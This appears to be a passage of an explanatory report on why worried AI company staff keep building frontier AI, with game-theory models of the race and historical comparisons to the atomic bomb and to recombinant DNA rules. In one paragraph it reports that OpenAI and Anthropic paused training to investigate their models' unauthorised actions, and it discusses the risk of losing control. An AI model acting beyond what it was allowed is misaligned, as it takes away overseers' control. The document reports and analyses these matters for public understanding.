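The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now or say what level of capability should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". Some do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment comparing an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and calling for coordination to slow the race. The wording is loose enough for both groups to sign, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped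 shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatures therefore show broad support for being able to slow down, but much less about when the signatories think that should happen.

### Resignations and risk estimates

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, because both companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no rival would be as responsible and were therefore determined to develop the technology first.

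Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable safety resignation or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. This time, colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave 5% for AI *ever* causing extinction or something similar. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers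 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). These are a few people's judgements, and colleagues who thought the risk negligible had less reason to post.

Two days before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than its best public one. But the warnings and incidents had some effect. Nolan also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions.

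Some people who left wanted to influence the companies from outside. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, so outsiders need to be able to check. In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) granted that insiders have better information and more resources, but thought their work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to shipping the next model. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received a commitment of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but, he wrote, lacked people.

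### What researchers say in private

The interviews by Field and colleagues give some idea of how people inside the companies talk when they are anonymous. The team invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, of whom seven worked at frontier companies and four used to work at one. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. According to the paper's abstract, 20 thought automated AI research was a top danger, but Bodkin and colleagues count 14 in the paper's chart of risk ratings.

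Company researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly and their leaders encouraged it. One participant said that raising them at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Several people at the companies noted that strong believers often leave academia for industry. That makes it less strange that worried employees keep building AI, since someone who expects it to become enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to want to work where it is developed. The University College London survey found the same mix of fear and haste among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable.

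### The race as a game

Most insiders who explain why they keep building mention competitors. A simple game shows how two companies can end up racing even though both would prefer that neither did. Each chooses to race or to slow down, and ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Racing while the other slows scores 4, because the winner takes the market. Both slowing scores 3, both racing 2, and slowing alone 1. In each pair of scores, Company A's comes first.

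| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will slow down still does better by racing. Getting both to slow down requires changing the scores, for example with a penalty of more than one point for racing.

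If each company fears an uncontrolled AI enough to prefer a joint slowdown to winning, the payoff when both slow down becomes 4, and the payoff for racing while the rival slows down becomes 3.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by slowing if B slows, but still does best by racing if B races. It is stable for both to slow or for both to race, and which one happens depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. If the ranks are treated as amounts, A should slow whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow.

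An employee who fears extinction ought to have this second set of preferences, since winning the race is worth little if everyone dies. For such people, a reliable way to check that rivals have slowed could be enough to make them slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, which is useful in a Stag Hunt but nearly useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Companies also face a legal obstacle, since, as Benton points out, they would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to hold back together.

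### How the danger changes the game

In November 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, which analyzes how the game between two players changes with the level of danger. Each player chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings that player a benefit of 1 and inflicts an expected damage, D, on both. If both start and the damages add up, each ends with 1 − 2D. If neither starts, both get 0. Starting changes a player's own score by 1 − D whatever the other does, which gives three cases.

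| Expected damage | Each player's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Start | Both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Start | Both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| Above 1 | Don't start | Both stay at 0 |

So when the damages add up, the Prisoner's Dilemma arises only if the danger, D, is moderate. If D is 3/4, both players start and each ends with −1/2. If D is 3/2, even a purely selfish player does better by not starting.

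The damages from two projects might not add up. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project would then add no danger, so a player whose rival has already started might as well start too and collect the benefit. With D above 1, this is a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one is going to light some anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suspects that people drift into this situation. The neighbours got used to lighting tiny candles and kept the habit when only large ones were on sale. AI companies likewise got used to pushing ahead when the systems were weak.

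The same model shows how much a player must trust the rival before holding back. When the two players' damages don't add together, a player should hold back if the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than 1/D. That threshold is two thirds at D = 3/2, but only a tenth at D = 10. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a loss 100 times as large as the benefit has a D of 10, and should start only if more than 90% sure that the rival will start. In this version, greater fear lowers the trust needed to hold back, so a frightened person who keeps racing must be almost certain that others will race regardless.

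Many worried employees seem to doubt that the AI race can be stopped. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quotes, that colleagues had accepted the race with something close to resignation and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such pessimism is more reasonable when there are more competitors. If each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

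Conitzer's model includes no reward for being first. This is a serious omission, because a large enough reward brings back the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the damages are not additive. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, evidently believes there is such a reward. According to Axios, he said in September that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

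### Careful people at the frontier

Competition explains why an existing AI company would race, but not why worried people would found or join one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff reason that if someone is going to build superintelligence, it had better be someone careful.

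This argument has some merit for a single employee. If a safety researcher resigns and someone less worried takes the job, the company will release nearly the same model with weaker checks. Bengio's advice, if widely followed, could leave the most dangerous projects to people who see no danger. The argument is weaker for someone whose job is to make models more capable, and weaker still for a whole company, because another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Bengio also observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, though at most one of these claims can be true.

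The argument also depends on the careful company behaving differently when safety and speed conflict. Anthropic recently said it was acting to put safety first in such cases, MPR News reports. But the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of abandoning earlier promises to pause unsafe development. Benton, an insider, thinks competition pushes *every* frontier company to spend too little on safety.

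### Money and love of the work

Money must keep some people in their jobs, though it is hard to say how many. In September, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Its employees have to stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Few people could give up that much money so easily, especially those who had already persuaded themselves that staying was responsible.

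Status and enjoyment may matter as much as money. Bengio describes years of playing down colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and could not face the thought that it might do harm. He did not need company shares to reason this way, and physicists at Los Alamos had felt a similar pull in 1945. These motives are not evidence about whether the danger is real, since a person can stay for the money and still be right that the work is dangerous or that leaving would make things worse.

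### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics see no contradiction in warning about AI while building it, because they think the warnings are advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors before a share sale.

Coxon denied in his resignation post that the warnings are marketing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Conitzer doubts that any company would market a product by how much damage it can do. Coxon also had no Anthropic shares to profit from, and Benton, who used to report to Hubinger, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. The publicity has also been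 unflattering. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. This is good evidence that the employees mean what they say, but it doesn't show that their employers never profit from the warnings.

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while boasting to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". He thinks the danger is real, not hype, and that Anthropic is making it worse. A company can consistently believe that a technology is both dangerous and profitable, but anyone who took the warnings at face value would expect Anthropic to be reluctant, and Tegmark sees no sign of that.

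Some people also suspect that AI companies issue warnings to invite rules that favour incumbents. Mandatory testing costs a giant company a tiny share of its revenue but might ruin a start-up. However, if the companies wanted strict rules, they should be lobbying for them. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses them of doing the opposite and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The companies might still welcome weak rules that they had helped to write. But a slowdown at the frontier would be a poor way to protect the leaders, because it would give everyone behind them time to catch up.

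## Nuclear physics, 1933 to 1946

Some nuclear physicists foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone could build one, and several of those who feared it most helped build it. AI company employees who worry about what they are building are in a similar position, and people who study AI risk have looked to this history for lessons. The United States passed a law on atomic energy within a year of bombing Hiroshima, but almost thirteen years after a physicist first thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

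### An idea without a mechanism

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". In London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls realising, as he crossed a street soon afterwards, that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

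Whether such a reaction grows depends on how many neutrons from each split nucleus split another. If the average is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is two, the number of splits doubles each round, and after 80 rounds about 10²⁴ nuclei have split, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard thought of weapons early because he had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

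Few physicists were interested, and they had decent reasons. Rutherford was discussing protons fired from an accelerator, a method that uses far more energy than it releases. Szilard's patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed. In an interview with Katja Grace of AI Impacts (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and points out that many of his ideas were wrong. Beryllium, an early candidate, looked promising only because physicists had the wrong figure for the mass of helium. On December 21, 1938, Szilard himself gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

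The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that prominent experts' dismissal of a technology is weaker evidence than it seems. Rutherford's example supports this, since he kept repeating his own dismissal until he died in 1937. But a physicist who ignored Szilard in 1934 was hardly neglecting a known danger. The only way to investigate it was to test all 92 elements one by one, and Szilard found this so boring that he hoped to hire someone else to do it.

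### Fermi's 10%

That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Szilard, by then in America, heard the news in January 1939 and saw that the fragments might release more neutrons. He expected war with Germany, so he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves.

When Szilard sent this suggestion to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" As Szilard told the story, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

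Szilard read the number the same way. He recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Suppose secrecy harms science by an amount *c*, and publishing does harm *H* if a chain reaction is possible. If that chance is 10%, secrecy is worthwhile when *H* is more than ten times *c*, and an atomic bomb in Hitler's hands would easily have met that condition. This assumes that secrecy works, and if it has only a one-in-five chance of working, *H* must be more than fifty times *c*. Someone could therefore accept Szilard's view of the danger and still reject his plan.

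Ord reports a similar misunderstanding at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. AI researchers thought it was conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it was conservative to assume faster progress.

Physicists also had little practice thinking about weapons. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, describes American-born nuclear physicists as so unused to military work that they hardly realised what to do. A small group of immigrants led the early efforts at secrecy. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), the idea of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939, but few people had thought hard about what it would mean for science or international relations.

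### Why the Paris group published

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was looking for the same neutrons. Szilard wrote to Joliot on February 2 to raise the possibility of secrecy and said that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote two days later without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews.

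By mid-March, both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought scientists had a duty to publish, but Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted him, and he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Then they learned that the French had already published their result in *Nature*.

A chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons per fission, which was still unpublished. On March 31, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed, though Bohr doubted that the plan would work.

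Joliot's group declined. They believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They expected nuclear power much sooner, and might have struggled to raise money for it if rivals published first. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, with no word from Fermi or Bohr. They doubted that everyone would comply, and thought private copies would probably reach Germany anyway. An American news release had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already made the same discovery, so the request seemed to come too late. On April 22, *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

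The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists wrote to their government, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, claims that Joliot's publication caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. Weart more cautiously describes these programmes as research into nuclear energy, which fits better with how impractical a bomb still seemed.

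The push for secrecy succeeded in June 1940, as France fell, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Scientists made this rule themselves, without a government order, about eighteen months after the discovery of fission and six years before Congress passed a law.

That spring, Fermi had reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

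### The Einstein letter and the Briggs committee

Szilard also tried to alert governments. He drafted a letter, dated August 2, 1939, to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that Szilard turned to Einstein partly because he was famous and partly because Szilard believed most scientists were afraid of making fools of themselves.

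Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army colonel said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, and the money arrived the following spring. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

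Early calculations gave officials little reason to hurry. In May 1939, Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot, estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons. In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, estimated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would need "a pound or two". Their figure was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb look practical, and Britain set up a committee to study one.

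That committee sent its findings to Washington in 1941. Briggs filed them away and had still not shown them to his scientists when Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Oliphant persuaded senior American scientists that a bomb was feasible, and they took the case to the government. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the project in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

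Wellerstein therefore doubts that the Einstein letter had much effect on when the bomb arrived. Ord gives Szilard more credit for getting the government involved, but agrees that Oliphant's visit led to the major commitment. The letter was an unusual warning because Einstein and Szilard wanted research to go faster, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

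### From worry to momentum

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

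The physicists calculated that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than it gained energy from fusion, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. A 1946 report on the calculations, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the losses always exceeded the gains, but it recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Compton later said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number.

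The project took this risk seriously, but wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. Ord thinks a separate team should have argued against going ahead. Good physicists can also be wrong about such things. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

The original reason for the project disappeared before the bomb was ready. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined to deter Germany, and he left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on a bomb. Hardly anyone followed him, and he later wrote that many colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

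In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. That month, a panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, reluctantly concluded that a non-lethal demonstration would not make Japan surrender.

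On July 17, the day after the first successful test, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan the surrender terms and a chance to accept them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

In 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer explained why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The argument about what to do with it, he said, comes after the technical success. *Black holes were born* (2023) recounts that in 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against hurrying to develop the bomb, partly because nobody could use it without committing genocide. A much better design appeared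 in 1951, and his opposition faded, although the new bomb would kill just as many people. His remark is less accurate about 1945, since the Chicago scientists raised their objections before the first test, though they had no say in the decision.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the lag

The scientists had more success after the war. Many of them went to Washington to oppose a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and Congress passed a different one, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The act gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and control of the plants that made it, and it kept information about atomic weapons secret by default. The commission took over from the army on January 1, 1947.

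| Starting point | Time until the law | Time until the commission took over |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea, September 1933 | Almost 13 years | Over 13 years |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | About 7½ years | About 8 years |
| First test, July 1945 | Just over 1 year | About 17 months |

The year 1933 is a poor starting point for measuring the government's delay, because Szilard had no mechanism and later gave up on the idea. Starting from 1938 is fairer, although for most of that time Congress could not have debated a law openly without revealing the project. The government responded very fast if the delay is measured from 1945.

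However, an American law could not stop other countries from building bombs, which was the danger that most worried the Franck committee. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, almost 25 years after the Franck Report.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ord uses the history of spying to argue against building powerful AI first and leaving safety research until just before the AI reaches general intelligence. Despite wartime security, major secrets from the American and British programmes reached the Soviet Union within about two months to two years. If AI secrets leaked as quickly, the leading developer would have little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up. This is a good reason to start safety research early, though, as Ord acknowledges, no other country's spies did nearly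 as well as the Soviet Union's.

The bomb was a wartime state project, so the government already owned most of what the Atomic Energy Act put under civilian control. AI development is mostly private. In 2022, Ord hoped that AI would avoid an arms race because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI was not a weapon. In September 2026, the American treasury secretary argued that the country cannot pause because China won't, which makes that hope look optimistic.

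Atomic bombs also needed scarce materials and enormous factories. Separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the project's budget, and by the end of the war America and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Advanced chips are scarce too, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost.

Physicists could also calculate much of what they needed to know. The British report of 1941 predicted that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 and produced about 13,000 tons, so the estimate was good enough for planning. In 1939, counting the neutrons released by fission had changed many sceptics' minds about whether a chain reaction was possible. Researchers who disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power have no comparable measurement to settle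 it.

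## Genetic engineering, 1971 to 1982

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists worldwide to stop two kinds of genetic engineering experiment, although no such experiment had hurt anyone. Biologists complied, unlike the physicists Szilard appealed to in 1939, and within two years the main American funder of the research had issued detailed safety rules. People who hope that AI researchers will restrain themselves often cite this case. It is an imperfect model in one respect, because the hazard turned out to be slight.

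Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. When a bacterium takes in this DNA, it copies the DNA each time it divides and may also make the protein that a foreign gene encodes, such as human insulin.

### The tumour-virus experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan on a summer course in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, who ran the course, was appalled. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped bacterium might spread cancer genes through the population. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Pollack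 contacted Berg to insist that the work stop.

Mertz dropped the experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Many of the people handling viruses by then were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions. Berg later tested the laboratory's staff and found that all of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, though nobody was ill.

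Some scientists thought such risks worth taking. At a safety meeting that Berg organised in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives the research would save. That argument is defensible if those who die are laboratory workers who know the risk, but Pollack was worried about everyone else.

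Berg's restraint did not hold the technology back for long. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, which made joining two pieces easy. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to combine plasmids carrying antibiotic-resistance genes, and grew the combination in *E. coli*. By October, with Berg's student John Morrow, they had done the same with frog DNA. Yi thinks that the suspension of the tumour-virus work gave Cohen and Boyer their chance. Berg was upset to lose the credit for gene cloning. A worried AI company that slowed down alone would likewise expect others to go ahead and take the credit.

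### The pause of 1974

Boyer described the first of these results at a conference in June 1973. Some scientists there were alarmed by how simple the method was, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

The committee that Berg assembled answered in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, or that would join animal virus DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential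 rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Berg and Singer later wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the whole field observed the pause. The 1974 letter had eminent backing, which Szilard's plan lacked when it reached Paris. The National Academy endorsed the letter, and it was signed by Cohen and Boyer, among others, who were giving up some of their own experiments. It also asked for less than Szilard's plan had. Biologists could continue most of their work, and they knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the rest.

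Even so, some Europeans suspected that the moratorium was a trick. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, reported hearing that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their early results while the moratorium kept others out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that European molecular biologists responded by helping to fund and organise the international meeting. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States, which probably made the eventual rules easier to accept abroad.

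### Asilomar

About 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers present, remembers the scientists as "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work" (Michigan Public, 2025). James Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments and interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks.

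Watson was right about the measurements. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gives the organisers' answer. They sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk, by a rough estimate of their danger, and required more containment for the riskier ones. They planned to start strict and revise the ranking as evidence arrived. They judged a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

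Agreement was easier because the participants realised they could make the work safer, without giving it up, by breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a report on the conference's fiftieth anniversary, writes that they also accepted reform because they feared the federal government would impose something harsher.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

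The NIH turned these principles into guidelines, which took effect on June 23, 1976, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines assigned each permitted type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. They also assigned experiments in *E. coli* a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, named after K-12, the usual laboratory strain.

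| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, of which about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
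| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

The reductions in risk from biological and physical barriers multiply. A litre of dense *E. coli* culture holds roughly a trillion cells, so if someone poured a litre of an EK2 strain down a drain, about 10,000 cells might survive. If the laboratory's physical barriers let only one cell in a million escape, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.01, provided that the hardy cells are no more likely than the others to escape. Volume also mattered, because a thousand-litre tank holds a thousand times as many cells that could escape.

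The guidelines were not law, so the NIH enforced them by threatening to withhold funding. This worked because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. The NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded.

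The NIH began loosening its rules on recombinant DNA research early. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that by 1978 the original rules had proved needlessly restrictive. The revised version of that December set out a procedure for changing them, which required 30 days' public notice, an open committee meeting and a final decision by the NIH's director. The NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain of *E. coli* in January 1980 and for more of them that November. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether, which made up about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies. When two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, the advisory committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

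This was fast for regulation. The guidelines came five years after Pollack's objection, a little over three years after Cohen and Boyer's experiment, and 23 months after the letter. Congress took longer to pass the Atomic Energy Act after the discovery of fission, but the NIH was regulating only people who took federal money.

### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, learned of the plan from a newspaper story in June 1976 and held public hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city council halted all recombinant DNA work there for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders.

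The board reported in January 1977 that the research could proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council passed an ordinance to that effect and banned P4 work. (The National Library of Medicine wrongly says that no local controls became law.) David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to the university's provost that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed. The residents took about half a year to understand a technical subject and reach a moderate decision, which is some evidence against leaving such matters to experts alone.

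Congress did less. Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977, and members proposed measures ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium. A bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A milder bill in 1980 would have required companies and other privately funded groups only to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it. Berg and Singer count the avoidance of restrictive national legislation among the benefits of the scientists' caution. The lack of legislation also left private companies free to ignore the guidelines, though Johnson reports that most followed them.

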